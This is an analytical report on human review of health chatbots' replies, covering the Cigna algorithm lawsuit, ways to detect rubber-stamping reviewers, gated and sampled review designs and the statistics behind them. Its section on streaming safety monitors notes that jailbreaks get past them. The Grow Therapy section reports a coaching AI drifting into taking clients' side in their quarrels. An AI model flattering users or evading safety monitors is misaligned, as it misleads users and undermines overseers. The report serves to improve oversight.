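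Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, and in March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case go ahead (Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025). Under the patients' health plans, a medical director was to decide whether treatment was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had complied because its doctors used the software. Drozd held that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plain language of the plan.

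The judge was ruling on whether the patients had a plausible case, not on whether Cigna had done what they alleged. He also dismissed their claim for the unpaid benefits, and removed three of the six plaintiffs because, according to Cigna, PxDx had not processed their insurance claims. Patients usually can't see how an insurer reached a decision, so they may struggle to show that software made it.

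By August 2026 two named plaintiffs remained in the case. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed a schedule for arguing whether the case can proceed as a class action, which would run until March 2027. An earlier order had set the trial for November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

State legislatures have moved faster. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars insurers from letting software deny care as medically unnecessary and leaves that decision to a licensed professional. A 2025 Arizona law requires a medical director to review each such denial individually and use independent medical judgement. These laws are clearer about what the doctor must do, but California already required doctors to make these decisions when Cigna was using PxDx, and the dispute is over whether they did. A medical director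 in Arizona could also break the rule by spending 1.2 seconds on a denial, and nobody would know without examining the logs.

### Finding rubber-stamping in the logs

Each month, Cigna sent its medical directors a scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared. A chatbot operator can keep similar records and use them to look for approvals that can't have involved real examination.

Take a 150-word reply to a 40-word question. At 240 words a minute,

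minimum reading time = (150 + 40) / 240 = 0.79 minutes, or about 48 seconds.

The example service allows 60 seconds, which leaves the reviewer only 12 to think after reading the reply. Skimming at twice the normal speed takes 24 seconds, so a reviewer who approves the reply in four seconds almost certainly hasn't read it.

Now suppose that four reviewers each handle 2,400 such replies in a week, of which 12 are faulty, and that the operator mixes in 20 more replies with planted errors. These invented logs include the pharmacist's:

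| Reviewer | Typical time per approval | Ordinary replies changed or stopped | Planted errors caught, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks "approve" on everything | 4 seconds | 0 | 0 |
| The pharmacist | 60 seconds | 3 | 5 |
| Wants the log to look good | 60 seconds | 100 | 1 |
| Careful and skilled | 60 seconds | 100 | 12 |

Review times can identify only the reviewers who click through without reading, and can't show what the others were doing for their 60 seconds. Barrett cites a Bloomberg report that some of Facebook's moderators in Texas streamed films while they worked. An operator could also make every recorded time look acceptable by disabling the "approve" button for 48 seconds, but this would only make reviewers wait longer.

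Short review times aren't always a bad sign. A reviewer may have approved the same standard answer about opening hours fifty times that week, or may block a reply because its first sentence is dangerous. The operator should therefore look only at approvals and compare the time spent on each with the length of its text. An average can hide rushed reviews, because a reviewer who spends five seconds on half her replies and 91 on the other half still averages 48.

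**Approval rate.** A reviewer can't correct more faulty replies than the total number she changes or stops, so

detection rate ≤ share of replies changed or stopped / fault rate.

The pharmacist changed three replies in 2,400, or 0.125%. At a fault rate of 0.5%, she caught at most 25% of the faults. This check needs no planted errors, but the operator has to know the fault rate from an independent source. It also needs enough replies. At 360 replies a day, even a perfect reviewer would find nothing to correct on about one day in six, but this would almost never happen over a week of 2,400 replies.

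The check can show only that a reviewer is failing, not that she is succeeding. The reviewer who wants a good log changes 100 replies, far more than the 12 faulty ones, and still misses nearly every planted error. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, points out in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that some official guidance treats a decision as fully automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. This encourages them to disagree for the sake of it. If the example service required reviewers to object to 5% of replies, each would have to object to 120 a week, and at least 108 of those would be correct.

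Counting edits is worse than counting objections, because a reviewer can change "take it with food" to "take with food" and move on, much as some of Biro's doctors did. Software could exclude cosmetic edits by counting only those that change a drug, a dose or how urgently the user should seek help, but judging by the Dartmouth study, many of those would still reflect taste.

In the table, only the last column separates a skilled reviewer from one who wants to look skilled. Even a few planted errors are informative. A reviewer who detects 60% of errors would miss five in a row only about 1% of the time (0.4⁵), so five straight misses warrant an explanation. The reviewer may still be reading everything, since someone who does so but catches only a quarter of the errors would miss five in a row 24% of the time. Time records can help distinguish that reviewer from one who approves responses without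 reading them.

This test can mislead too. Reviewers may recognise planted conversations by their style or warn each other about them, and then check those replies more carefully than the rest. An operator who wants a high score can plant obvious errors, such as a tenfold overdose, but no missing warnings like the one about lisinopril. Somebody who doesn't benefit from the result should choose the errors, ideally by adapting real mistakes the service has made.

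I would trust planted errors most and use the time record as an easy-to-collect warning sign. Reviewers who know that the operator ranks them on speed or edits will work faster or make more edits. They can also try to score well on planted errors, but as long as they can't tell which replies are planted, they can only do so by finding errors.

### Who answers for an empty review

Green studied 41 policies that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. Many specify "meaningful" oversight, but none gives a standard for deciding whether a particular arrangement qualifies.

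Green's best example of misplaced blame comes from Detroit, where police wrongfully arrested a Black man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The companies behind the software blamed the officers who had used it, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigation. But the chief himself admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it, even if the officers could have investigated more thoroughly. Green notes that officials can praise an algorithm for outperforming people and, when it fails, blame the person who was supposed to catch the error.

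One reply is that a named reviewer at least keeps someone answerable, and Cigna's case gives this some support. Van Terheyden's letter carried a doctor's signature, and its vague wording made him suspect that she hadn't taken much care. The promise that a medical director would decide also gave the patients their strongest legal argument. If the plans had said that software would compare two codes, Cigna would have kept its promise. A duty to review can therefore help people even when the review is a formality, because it gives them something to enforce.

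The patients sued Cigna rather than the directors who signed the denials. That seems right, because Cigna designed the software, decided what the directors would see and measured how fast they worked. According to ProPublica, Cigna's lawyers had approved the idea, and the company had used the system for more than a decade before the public learned of it. During that time, the signatures made the denials look like medical decisions, which created the false sense of security that Green warns about.

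Before an agency uses an algorithm for important decisions, Green would require it to justify the choice in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and win public approval. He wrote this for governments, and a public vote on every health chatbot would be excessive, but the demand for evidence applies well to chatbots too. An operator that says its chatbot is safe because pharmacists review the replies should have to show what share of planted errors the pharmacists catch, and should be accountable for the result.

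His view of reviewers is arguably too bleak. Much of his evidence comes from judges and police officers using predictions about people, where nobody can look up the right answer, and he accepts that better design could improve oversight, though by an unknown amount. A pharmacist who has the patient's medicines on her screen has an easier job. She should be held responsible if she approves replies without reading them, but the operator should be held responsible if she read them properly and missed the fault because it gave her too little time or hid the lisinopril.

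## Reviewing only the high-stakes replies before delivery

Most of a health chatbot's replies don't need a pharmacist's approval, such as those that ask how long the pain has lasted, explain what a blood test measures or give a clinic's opening hours. If the operator can separate these from the few that could hurt someone, the chat can stay live while the pharmacist checks only the risky ones. The operator can do this by holding back every reply of a certain type, restricting the chatbot to answers a professional has already approved, or having software pick out suspicious drafts.

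### Holding back individual advice

Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a version of AMIE that interviews patients but may not advise them. The system may not give a diagnosis based on the patient's own symptoms or results, or recommend a treatment, test, referral or lifestyle change for that specific patient.

AMIE interviews the patient, then summarises the information it has gathered so that the patient can correct mistakes. A separate "guardrail agent" checks each reply for individual advice before the patient sees it and rewrites it if necessary, up to three times. When an actor playing a patient asked whether the symptoms could mean cancer, AMIE acknowledged the worry but declined to discuss possible diagnoses.

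After the interview, AMIE writes a medical note and drafts a message telling the patient the likely diagnosis and next steps. A doctor reviews both alongside the transcript on a screen called the "clinician cockpit". She can edit the note and the message, then either approve the message or request a follow-up consultation. The patient gets no diagnosis until she acts, so this is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, but nobody has to wait at a screen for the review.

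The experiment used 60 invented cases. Actors played each case in three text chats, one with AMIE, one with an early-career doctor, and one with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians followed the same ban as AMIE and wrote their own notes and messages. Twenty doctors with more experience reviewed the cases without knowing who had done the interviews, and independent doctors then rated the results.

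| | AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews free of individual advice | 90% | 92% | 72% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 82% | 63% | 53% |
| Patient message approved, with or without edits | 93% | 93% | 80% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68% | 43% | 35% |

The comparison probably makes AMIE look better than it is. The clinicians had no training in this format, and doctors in particular are used to giving advice as they ask questions.

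The results are much less encouraging about what the review added. The reviewing doctors' edits improved AMIE's diagnoses in four of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. The raters thought the doctors had failed to edit the patient message appropriately in 43% of cases. But the reviewers consistently corrected details that AMIE had made up, and their edits improved its recommendations for follow-up. Some of the edits that seemed to make things worse may also reflect disagreement between doctors about what a good note contains.

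These reviewers had the time, information, competence and authority that meaningful review requires. Nobody knows what share of dangerous errors they would catch, because the researchers didn't plant any.

Reviewing a case took about 60% as long as a doctor's full text consultation in an earlier study. A doctor could therefore review ten cases in the time needed for six consultations, a useful but modest saving. *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* (Stutz and Harris, 2025) also reports that reviewers found the work mentally demanding and that AMIE's long notes slowed them down.

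On the example service, 100,000 replies might make up 10,000 conversations of ten replies each. If every conversation ended in advice and each review took ten minutes, the reviewers would need 1,667 hours a day, the same as for reading every reply separately. The operator saves labour only if reviews are shorter or many conversations end without advice. But reviewers can spread the work over the day, and each patient waits once instead of ten times.

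Taken literally, the ban on individual advice would also stop AMIE from telling someone with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance. Several reviewing doctors wanted options beyond approving the message or requesting a follow-up, including referring the patient directly to emergency care. An operator that holds back individual advice needs an exception for emergencies.

The later trial with real patients in Boston didn't use the ban. AMIE told patients about possible diagnoses at the end of the chat, with disclaimers, while a doctor watched live. According to Brodeur and colleagues, AMIE's top-ranked diagnosis matched the final diagnosis in 56% of cases, and its full list included the final diagnosis in 90%. The clinicians who later saw these patients were supposed to read the transcript first, but in 16 of 60 survey responses they said they hadn't had the chance. Staff had to email the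 transcripts, so better software would probably help. Still, a gate would have withheld the diagnoses from patients until a clinician had read them, which sending clinicians the transcripts did not do.

*Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026) announces a larger trial that will compare Google's AI with standard care for real patients. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes the trial as ongoing.

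Vanderbilt Health, an American hospital system, already uses a simpler version of this design. When a patient selects "medical question" in the online portal, an AI assistant can ask a few follow-up questions and help write a clearer message to the care team. The man with the bad back would get his answer from a clinician, who would be more likely to learn about the lisinopril.

### Answers approved in advance

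Professionals can also do all the reviewing before the chatbot launches. Woebot Health, which made a mental health chatbot, described using a language model only to interpret the user's message and select a reply that a person had written. It limited AI-generated replies to supervised research studies.

If the example service switched to 500 approved answers and three pharmacists each spent ten minutes checking every answer, the review would take 250 hours once, compared with 1,667 hours every day for full review. The pharmacists could look things up and argue about the wording. If each of them caught 60% of the errors and their misses were unrelated, only about 6% of errors (0.4³) would get past all three. Any remaining error would reach everyone who asked that question, but the operator could fix it for all of them at once.

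The drawback is that approved answers cover far fewer situations. An opinion column in MedCity News (2025) objects that scripted chatbots can't tailor their responses to the context as language models do. For a service that covers 200 medicines, there are

200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 pairs.

At ten minutes each, one pharmacist could check an answer for every pair of medicines in about 3,300 hours, which full review would use in only two days. But many patients take more than two medicines. Checking the 1.3 million possible sets of three would take 219,000 hours, and accounting for kidney disease, pregnancy and age would multiply the number again.

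In practice, the operator would write general answers, such as "If you take medicine for blood pressure, ask a pharmacist before you take ibuprofen." That protects the man with the bad back only if he knows that lisinopril is a blood pressure medicine.

The software can also choose the wrong answer. If a user writes "I can't take ibuprofen, so what else is there?" and the software mistakes this for a question about how to take ibuprofen, he gets an accurate answer that could harm him. Displaying the question each answer was written for would help users notice a mismatch.

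Approved answers work best for questions that many people ask in much the same way. They also suit emergencies, because "call an ambulance now" doesn't need tailoring and shouldn't wait for a reviewer.

### Letting software choose what people review

A screening model can read every draft and flag some of them for a person. Assume that it flags 90% of the example service's faulty replies and 2% of its correct ones. Then

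faulty replies flagged = 500 × 0.90 = 450

correct replies flagged = 99,500 × 0.02 = 1,990.

Reviewing these 2,440 drafts at a minute each takes about 41 hours a day, so the service needs seven reviewers on shift instead of 280. If they catch 60% of the flagged faults, they stop 270, nearly as many as the 300 that full review would stop. Each correction takes nine minutes of review instead of five and a half hours.

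Queues are manageable too. In the busiest hour, 244 drafts need review, and the Erlang formula gives an average wait of about three seconds before review with seven reviewers at their desks. If flags fell at random, 22% of people who received ten replies would have at least one held for review, so most users would never notice the system.

These figures depend on several assumptions, including that one minute is enough to review a draft. A reviewer who joined the ten-turn conversation described earlier would have to read 1,100 words on average, which takes more than four and a half minutes. At that rate, reviewing the flagged drafts would take 186 hours a day and 31 reviewers, still far fewer than 280.

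The 90% detection rate may also be too high for faults like the missing warning about lisinopril, because the AI checkers that Fox and colleagues tested were little better than chance at detecting omissions. If half of the 500 faults were omissions and the model flagged only half of those, it would flag 350 faults in total and reviewers would stop 210.

The most important assumption is that the faults people miss are unrelated to those the model misses. Reviewing only flagged replies stops 250 faults if reviewers would have caught all 50 that the model fails to flag, and 300 if they would have missed all 50. In the second case, flagging is as effective as full review, but only because full review would miss the same 50 faults.

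Faults that reviewers can't recognise can also mislead an operator about how safe its service is. Operators often test a screening model on faults that people have found. Suppose people can recognise only 300 of the day's 500 faults and the model flags 270 of those. The test would give a detection rate of 90%, and the operator would believe that 30 faults a day reach users. The true number would be 230, because reviewers would approve the 200 faults they can't recognise even if the model flagged them. More reviewers of the same kind wouldn't help. The operator would need a check with different weaknesses, such as a drug database that compares each draft with the user's medicines.

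With flagging, about 18% of the drafts reviewers see are faulty, compared with 0.5% under full review. The research on rare targets suggests that reviewers should therefore catch a larger share of the faults in them. They would match full review if they caught two-thirds of the flagged faults. But four in five flags would be false alarms, and reviewers might learn to dismiss them, as doctors dismiss prescribing warnings. If reviewers caught only 40% of the flagged faults, they would stop 180, fewer than under full review.

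An operator could also leave people out and have the software replace every flagged draft with a suggestion to ask a pharmacist:

| What happens to the drafts | Reviewer-hours a day | Faulty replies stopped, of 500 | Effect on correct replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviews every draft | 1,667 | 300 | 99,500 delayed |
| A person reviews the flagged drafts | 41 | 270 | 1,990 delayed |
| Software withholds the flagged drafts | 0 | 450 | 1,990 withheld |

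The main advantage of reviewers over automatic withholding is that they release correct replies, up to 1,990 of them. They also release 180 faulty replies that the software had caught. That is about 11 correct replies for each faulty one, so using reviewers is better only if delivering a faulty reply does less than about 11 times as much harm as withholding a correct one. For drug doses, the harm is probably greater than that, so the operator should withhold the draft unless a reviewer has a good way of checking it.

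Included Health, an American healthcare company, has tried a related design in which software sorts patients' questions instead of the AI's draft replies. The company's *A peer-reviewed blueprint for safe, AI-led clinical guidance* describes a pilot with half of its patients in the summer of 2025. The software classified each question as standard, high-risk or emergency, so that staff could handle the riskier ones. It classified and routed 80% of questions appropriately, but failed to trigger the safeguard in 1.7% of high-risk cases. The AI's guidance in those cases was still accurate. The number of standard questions that went straight to staff fell by 65%.

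Sorting questions is fast because it can happen before the AI writes anything. But "Can I take ibuprofen for my back?" looks like a standard question, and only the combination of the answer and the user's lisinopril makes it dangerous, so an operator would be wise to screen the draft as well.

### Checking a reply while it appears

Chatbots usually display a reply while the model is still writing it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. As *PGuard* (2026) points out, a check that runs only on the finished text can't prevent harm from what the user has already read. The operator has to either hold the whole reply until the check finishes or check the text as it appears.

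*From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes a monitor that checks each new token and cuts the reply off after a set number of harmful ones. A lower limit stops harmful text sooner but is likely to cut off more harmless replies. *FreoStream* (2026) explains that such monitors make mistakes because they work without access to the rest of the reply. They block harmless text about sensitive subjects and miss harmful text that users obtain with "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

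*SentGuard* (2026) instead checks whole sentences, holding each one while the model continues writing and displaying it only if it passes. This gives the check more context, but the user sees text slightly later. The system in *Predict, Don't React* (2026) estimates whether the likely continuations of an unfinished reply would be harmful, so it can intervene before the harmful part appears.

These methods suit text that is harmful in itself, such as instructions for violence. They would do little for the man with the bad back. "Yes, ibuprofen helps with back pain" is true. Until the reply ends, the software cannot confirm that the warning about lisinopril is missing, and by then he already has his answer.

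Streaming also works poorly with human review. If software flags a reply halfway through, the user may act on the half already shown while waiting for the reviewer. A health service should probably hold each reply until the screening model has checked all of it. A short reply takes only a few seconds to generate, so the added wait would be small.

### What the user sees and how a person takes over

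When a draft goes to a reviewer, the chat could display "A pharmacist is checking this answer, which usually takes about a minute." Meanwhile, the chatbot could ask what other medicines the user takes. That makes the wait feel shorter and gives the pharmacist information she may need. If no reviewer is free within a few minutes, the software should send an approved message with a phone number instead of the draft, because nearly one in five held drafts is faulty.

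Alan, a French health insurer, has a detailed procedure for handing a conversation to a doctor, described in *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024). Patients who open Alan's medical chat can start with an AI called Mo or wait for a doctor. Mo's messages appear immediately, and a doctor must rate each one within 15 minutes. If the doctor hides a message, the patient can see that something was hidden, and the doctor must take over the chat. The doctor can also stop Mo at any time, after which it never resumes. Message bubbles in different colours show whether the patient is talking to the AI or to a person. When Mo's part ends, the doctor reads the whole conversation and writes to the patient to confirm or add to the advice.

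In a three-week trial, Mo handled 298 complete conversations. Doctors rated 95% of them good or excellent and considered none dangerous overall. But doctors review Mo's replies only after delivery, and a patient can take a tablet long before the 15 minutes are up. An operator could copy Alan's handover procedure but hold risky messages until the doctor has read them.

Human review in ChatGPT deals with emergencies rather than wrong answers. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult name someone OpenAI may alert. If automatic monitoring detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user it may notify this person. A small team of trained reviewers, which aims to finish in under an hour, then decides whether to send an alert. The alert gives no details of the chat. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* adds that a conversation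 goes to these reviewers only if the user has received the notice.

Another team handles threats to other people. Noor Al-Sibai of Futurism quotes OpenAI as saying that its reviewers can ban accounts and that the company may refer imminent threats to the police.

These reviewers decide whether to alert someone or act against an account, not whether to approve ChatGPT's next reply. An hour is reasonably fast for contacting a friend, but a live chat may run to dozens of messages in that time.

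Taking over a chat is also much more work than approving a draft. If a person took over for ten minutes after every flag on the example service, the 2,440 daily flags would require 407 hours of work and 68 staff. Good handover notes can reduce that time. The ten doctors who helped design the clinician cockpit all wanted a standard medical note with access to the full transcript. For the ibuprofen question, the pharmacist would need to see the draft, the reason for the flag and the user's list of medicines first.

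### General information that works as advice

Holding back individual advice protects users only if they don't act on general information in the same way. Suppose the chatbot tells the man with the bad back, "I can't advise you personally, but most adults can take ibuprofen for back pain." Professional regulation often depends on the distinction between general information like this and advice, but the man just wants to know if he can take a tablet, so he will probably take the ibuprofen.

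Even trained people struggle to tell which replies contain individual advice. Before the AMIE experiment, three medical students labelled 1,309 turns from earlier AMIE conversations on this question and agreed on 80% of them. The language model behind the guardrail agent later matched the final labels 96% of the time, but that figure may be too high because the labels came from the two students who agreed with each other most. In one interview, AMIE suggested that a patient keep a more detailed record of blood pressure readings, and the raters didn't count this as definite advice.

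It is better to select replies for review by whether they might change what the user does next than by whether they are phrased as advice. The operator would then hold back the sentence about most adults or require it to include the main exceptions. "People who take lisinopril or similar medicines should avoid ibuprofen unless a doctor agrees" is also general information, and it would have kept him safe without any review.

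### Harm that builds up over a conversation

Replies that are each acceptable alone can be harmful together. A chatbot might suggest paracetamol for a headache in its second reply and a cold remedy in its ninth. Many cold remedies contain paracetamol, so the user could take a double dose. A reviewer who saw either reply alone would approve it, and a screening model that reads one draft at a time would miss the problem too.

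The screening model can read the whole conversation, but long conversations are harder for software too. According to CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*, OpenAI has acknowledged that its safety features are more reliable in short conversations and may weaken in long ones. The operator could keep a list of everything the chatbot has recommended and check each new draft against it. It could also send a conversation to a human reviewer after a certain number of replies about the same symptom, even if no single draft looks suspicious.

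### Users who go elsewhere

Suppose 30% of the example service's users switch to another chatbot when the service holds their reply. Of the 450 people whose faulty drafts are flagged, 135 leave, and the reviewers protect 60% of the remaining 315, or 189 people instead of 270. Those who leave may get better advice elsewhere, but they may also get the same bad advice, especially if they don't mention the lisinopril again.

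Holding back all individual advice gives people a stronger reason to leave, because the answer they came for may take hours. We can't tell from the AMIE experiment how many would leave, since its patients were actors who had been told not to expect a diagnosis. Real patients have other options. In the Boston trial, 24% had already used a chatbot for their own health and 37% used one several times a week. When Alan offered patients a choice between starting with Mo and waiting for a doctor, 81% of those who responded chose Mo.

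However, selective review doesn't have to make users less satisfied. Included Health (2026) reports that patients in its pilot were about as satisfied as a comparison group, even though the assistant passed risky questions to staff. Most users got an immediate answer, and the rest waited for a clinician who could help them.

An operator should therefore hold as few replies for review as it safely can and count the users who leave during each wait. Otherwise it will record that the pharmacist stopped a dangerous reply even when the user has already found the same advice elsewhere.

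## Reviewing a sample after delivery

To avoid making anyone wait, an operator can deliver every reply immediately and have people review a sample later. The pharmacist might start her morning by reading 360 replies that the software picked at random from the day before. If one of them advises the man with the bad back to take ibuprofen, she is too late to stop it, because he read it yesterday. But she can report it, and the operator can make the chatbot ask about other medicines before it recommends a painkiller, so that everyone who asks that question afterwards gets a better answer.

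The sample also gives the operator an estimate of the fault rate. Reading 1,000 of the example service's replies a day takes about 17 hours at a minute each, so the operator needs three reviewers instead of 280.

### What a sample can find

Let *p* be the fault rate and *n* the number of replies in a random sample. Each reply is sound with probability 1 − p. If faults occur independently, all of them are sound with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

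chance that the sample contains a faulty reply = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A sample of 1,000 replies has a 99% chance of including at least one faulty reply if one in 200 is faulty, but only about a 10% chance if one in 10,000 is.

A reviewer still has to notice the fault. If *d* is the detection rate, then

chance that reviewers find a faulty reply = 1 − (1 − dp)ⁿ.

At a detection rate of 60%, the chances fall to 95% for the common fault and 6% for the rare one. Reviewer error therefore matters much less than in review before delivery, at least for common faults, because a reviewer who misses one in a sample will probably see another like it soon, whereas a fault missed in a held reply reaches a user. Seeing more examples doesn't help with faults that reviewers can't recognise at all.

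Finding a rare fault can take weeks. A fault that affects one reply in 10,000 reaches ten users a day. Reviewers who catch 60% of the faulty replies they read need 50 days of samples to have a 95% chance of finding it, and by then about 500 people have received it.

Suppose the reviewers find nothing. The fault rate could still be above zero, and a shortcut called the rule of three gives a limit on how high it is likely to be. Start from the fault rate at which a clean sample would be a 5% fluke:

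(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If reviewers find no faults in n replies, the operator can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below 3/n, or below 3/(dn) if reviewers catch only a fraction d of faults. For 1,000 clean replies, the limit is 0.3% with perfect reviewers and 0.5% with reviewers who catch 60% of faults. The example service's actual fault rate is 0.5%, so even though it delivers 500 faulty replies a day, those reviewers would have about a 5% chance of finding no faults in a sample of 1,000.

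These limits depend on the number of replies in the sample and hardly at all on the share of traffic it represents. Reviewers learn nearly as much from a thousand replies whether the service sends 100,000 a day or ten million. At a clinic that sends 300 a day, a 1% sample is three replies, from which reviewers can learn almost nothing.

Reviewers need to read more replies to measure the fault rate than to find a single fault. If perfect reviewers find five faulty replies in a day's sample of 1,000, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.16% and 1.2%. Finding 35 in a week's sample of 7,000 narrows that range to between 0.35% and 0.7%. One day with more faults than usual is therefore weak evidence that the service has got worse.

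Sampling whole conversations is usually better than sampling single replies. With ten-turn conversations like the one described earlier, reviewing 1,000 scattered replies takes 76 hours instead of 17, because a reviewer has to read what came before each one. Reading 100 complete conversations, which also contain 1,000 replies, takes 14 hours. The drawback is that faults cluster. If 2% of conversations contain two or three faulty replies each and the rest contain none, a sample of 100 has only an 87% chance of including a faulty one. But in 76 hours reviewers could read about 550 conversations, which would almost certainly include several faulty ones.

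### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

Reviewers also label correct replies as faulty. If they do this to a share *f* of correct replies, then

share labelled faulty = dp + f(1 − p)

and solving for p gives

p = (share labelled faulty − f) / (d − f).

Epidemiologists use the same correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

If 0.5% of replies are faulty, reviewers who catch 60% of faulty replies and object to 4% of correct ones will label about 43 replies faulty in a sample of 1,000, and only three of those labels will be right. An operator that reported the raw figure would put its fault rate at 4.3%, more than eight times the true rate. The formula corrects this to 0.5%, but only if the operator knows precisely how often reviewers object to correct replies (f). An operator that believed f was 3.5% would get 1.4%.

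A second check is safer than relying on f. A senior pharmacist could spend ten minutes on each of the 43 objections, about seven hours' work, and throw out the mistaken ones. The formula then becomes

p = share confirmed faulty / d

and three confirmed faults in 1,000 imply five real ones. If a test with planted errors puts the detection rate at 60%, give or take nine points, that uncertainty alone leaves the fault rate between 0.43% and 0.59%.

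Ecologists have another method, which they use to count fish. They catch some, mark them, release them and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Two pharmacists can do the same by reading one sample separately:

total faults ≈ faults the first finds × faults the second finds / faults both find.

If two reviewers each find 21 faults in the same week's sample and have 13 in common, the estimated total is 34. This method needs no planted errors, but it doubles the reading and assumes that the reviewers miss faults independently. If both tend to miss subtle omissions, they will agree on more of the faults they find, and the estimate will be too low. With 19 in common, it would be 23. The result is best treated as a minimum for this reason.

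### Designs from factories and auditors

Factories faced a similar problem because testing every shell or fuse was slow, and some tests destroyed the item. In acceptance sampling, an inspector tests some items from a batch and accepts the whole batch if no more than a set number are defective.

A live chat has no batches, but a new version of the model can serve as one. Before release, the operator has it answer 1,000 old questions, and releases it if reviewers find at most five faulty answers. The chance of release depends on both the new version and the reviewers:

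| New version's fault rate | Chance of release with perfect reviewers | Chance of release if reviewers catch 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 98% | over 99% |
| 0.5% | 62% | 92% |
| 1% | 7% | 45% |

A version with twice the example service's fault rate would almost always fail if reviewers were perfect, but it passes nearly half the time with ordinary reviewers, so the operator should lower the fault limit or read more answers. Testing on old questions is also incomplete, because users might have asked something different after getting the new version's answers.

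In 1943 Harold Dodge, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, published a plan for goods that leave a production line one after another. The inspector checks every item until a set number in a row, *i*, are sound. From then on he checks only a random share, *s*. As soon as he finds a defect he goes back to checking everything. In the long run,

share of items checked = s / (s + (1 − s)(1 − p)ⁱ).

Suppose the example service requires 1,000 sound replies in a row and then checks 1%. At a fault rate of one in 10,000, reviewers would read 1.1% of replies. At one in 200, they would read 60%, so the plan increases review when faults are more common. However, the results depend heavily on how many faults reviewers catch. At the higher fault rate, reviewers who catch only 60% of the faults they read would reach 1,000 apparently sound replies in a row much more easily, and so would read only 17% of replies.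 They would stop about 10% of all faults, compared with 60% for perfect reviewers.

The plan also requires hundreds of reviewers on standby, which no chat service has. An operator could instead apply the plan to one topic at a time. If a reviewer finds a bad answer about painkillers, the service could hold every reply about painkillers for review until enough in a row are sound. If these replies make up 1% of traffic, reviewers would have to read 1,000 a day.

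Auditors don't give every invoice the same chance of selection. In one common method each dollar has an equal chance, so a $10,000 invoice is ten times as likely to come up as a $1,000 one. A chat operator can likewise take more of the replies that a screening model flags, but it must then undo the imbalance when it estimates the fault rate. It does this by giving each fault a weight:

weight of a fault = 1 / chance that the sample included that reply.

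With the screening model described earlier, the example service has 2,440 flagged replies a day, 450 of them faulty, and 97,560 unflagged replies, 50 of them faulty. If perfect reviewers read 500 replies from each group, they would find about 92 faults among the flagged ones. An operator who combined the two samples without weights would conclude that 9.2% of all replies are faulty, 18 times the true rate. Counting each of those 92 faults as about 4.9 gives the correct total of 450 faulty flagged replies.

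Each fault found in the sample of unflagged replies counts as 195 in the estimate. On three days out of four, the 500 unflagged replies sampled contain no faults, so the estimate for that group is zero. The operator has to combine about a month of samples to get near the true figure of 50 a day. This part of the sample is worth keeping, even though reviewers spend half their time on it and find almost nothing, because it is the only part that can reveal what the screening model misses. Lawyers who use software to search for relevant documents also check a sample of the documents the software rejected, which they call an elusion test.

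### Grow Therapy's AI coach

Grow Therapy, an American company that connects patients with more than 25,000 mental health clinicians, runs a chatbot that coaches therapy clients between sessions. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company supervised 352,649 of these conversations over ten months. The paper rejects clinician review of every reply, partly because it would be impractical and partly because research like Mackworth's suggests that reviewers would stop noticing rare errors.

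The company does not allow the coach to diagnose, recommend medicines, change a treatment plan or handle a crisis. The coach refers clients to their therapist instead. Psychologists wrote test conversations with simulated clients, including one who asks for help with anxiety and gradually reveals that he is taking more than his prescribed dose. The company also hired outside specialists to attack the system, and tested the coach with a small group of clients before the wider launch.

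A separate safety model reads each message from the client while the coaching model writes its answer. If there are mild signs of trouble, the system asks how the client is and suggests support. If a client expresses active suicidal thoughts, it pauses the conversation, displays a crisis line and notifies the therapist, who decides whether to restore access. This is fast enough for live chat because no person has to approve anything. But the safety model checks the client's messages for danger, so it might not react to a harmful answer to a calm question like the one about ibuprofen.

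Another model scores every conversation for qualities such as empathy, safety and effectiveness. Psychologists and clinical social workers then read some of the conversations. They prioritize those in which the safety system intervened, and read a larger share of those with low scores or unusual length. They also read a random sample of unflagged conversations.

The clinicians found two faults that the company then repaired. The safety system was sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources they didn't need, so the company adjusted the system's thresholds. The coach was also taking clients' side in their quarrels with other people, partly because it retained so much of the conversation that its responses gradually came to reflect the client's view. The company shortened its memory. Scult and colleagues report that later evaluations confirmed both repairs.

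A reviewer approving one reply at a time could easily have missed the second fault, because a sympathetic sentence about a difficult friend looks fine on its own. The company's automatic measures might not have exposed it either. Clients used more hopeful language by the end of 61.9% of conversations, but a coach that agrees with everything could well produce that result.

Clinicians confirmed that flagged conversations were of lower quality about four times as often as unflagged ones. Scult and colleagues conclude that the flags capture a substantial proportion of the problems, but a ratio can't show this without the share of conversations that were flagged. If the scoring model flagged 10% of conversations, then

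share of poor conversations flagged = (0.1 × 4) / (0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1) = 31%.

More than two-thirds of the poor conversations would then be in the unflagged group. If it flagged 30%, it would capture 63%.

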